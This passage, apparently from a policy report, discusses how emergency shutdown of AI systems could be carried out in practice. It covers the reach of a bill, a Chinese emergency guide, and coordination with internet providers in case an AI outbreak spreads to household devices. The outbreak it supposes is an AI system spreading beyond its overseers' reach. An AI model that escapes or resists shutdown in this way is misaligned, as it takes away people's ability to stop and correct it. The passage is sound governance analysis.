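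By default, the bill covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from offering access to a very expensive model through a hosted service or something similar. Officials could change those definitions, but an order to a developer would still not reach copies on household devices. Colgan and colleagues similarly say that current proposals in general concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to carry out the decision.

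*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that in September 2025 a Chinese standards committee issued a guide to emergencies involving generative AI services. But no national plan gives its government authority over devices in other countries.

Somani and colleagues recommend that AI developers, government AI safety institutes and the relevant departments coordinate better, and that developers hold regular exercises. For an outbreak on household devices, internet providers and router makers would need to take part too, because they can reach the infected homes and most AI developers have no connection to those homes.
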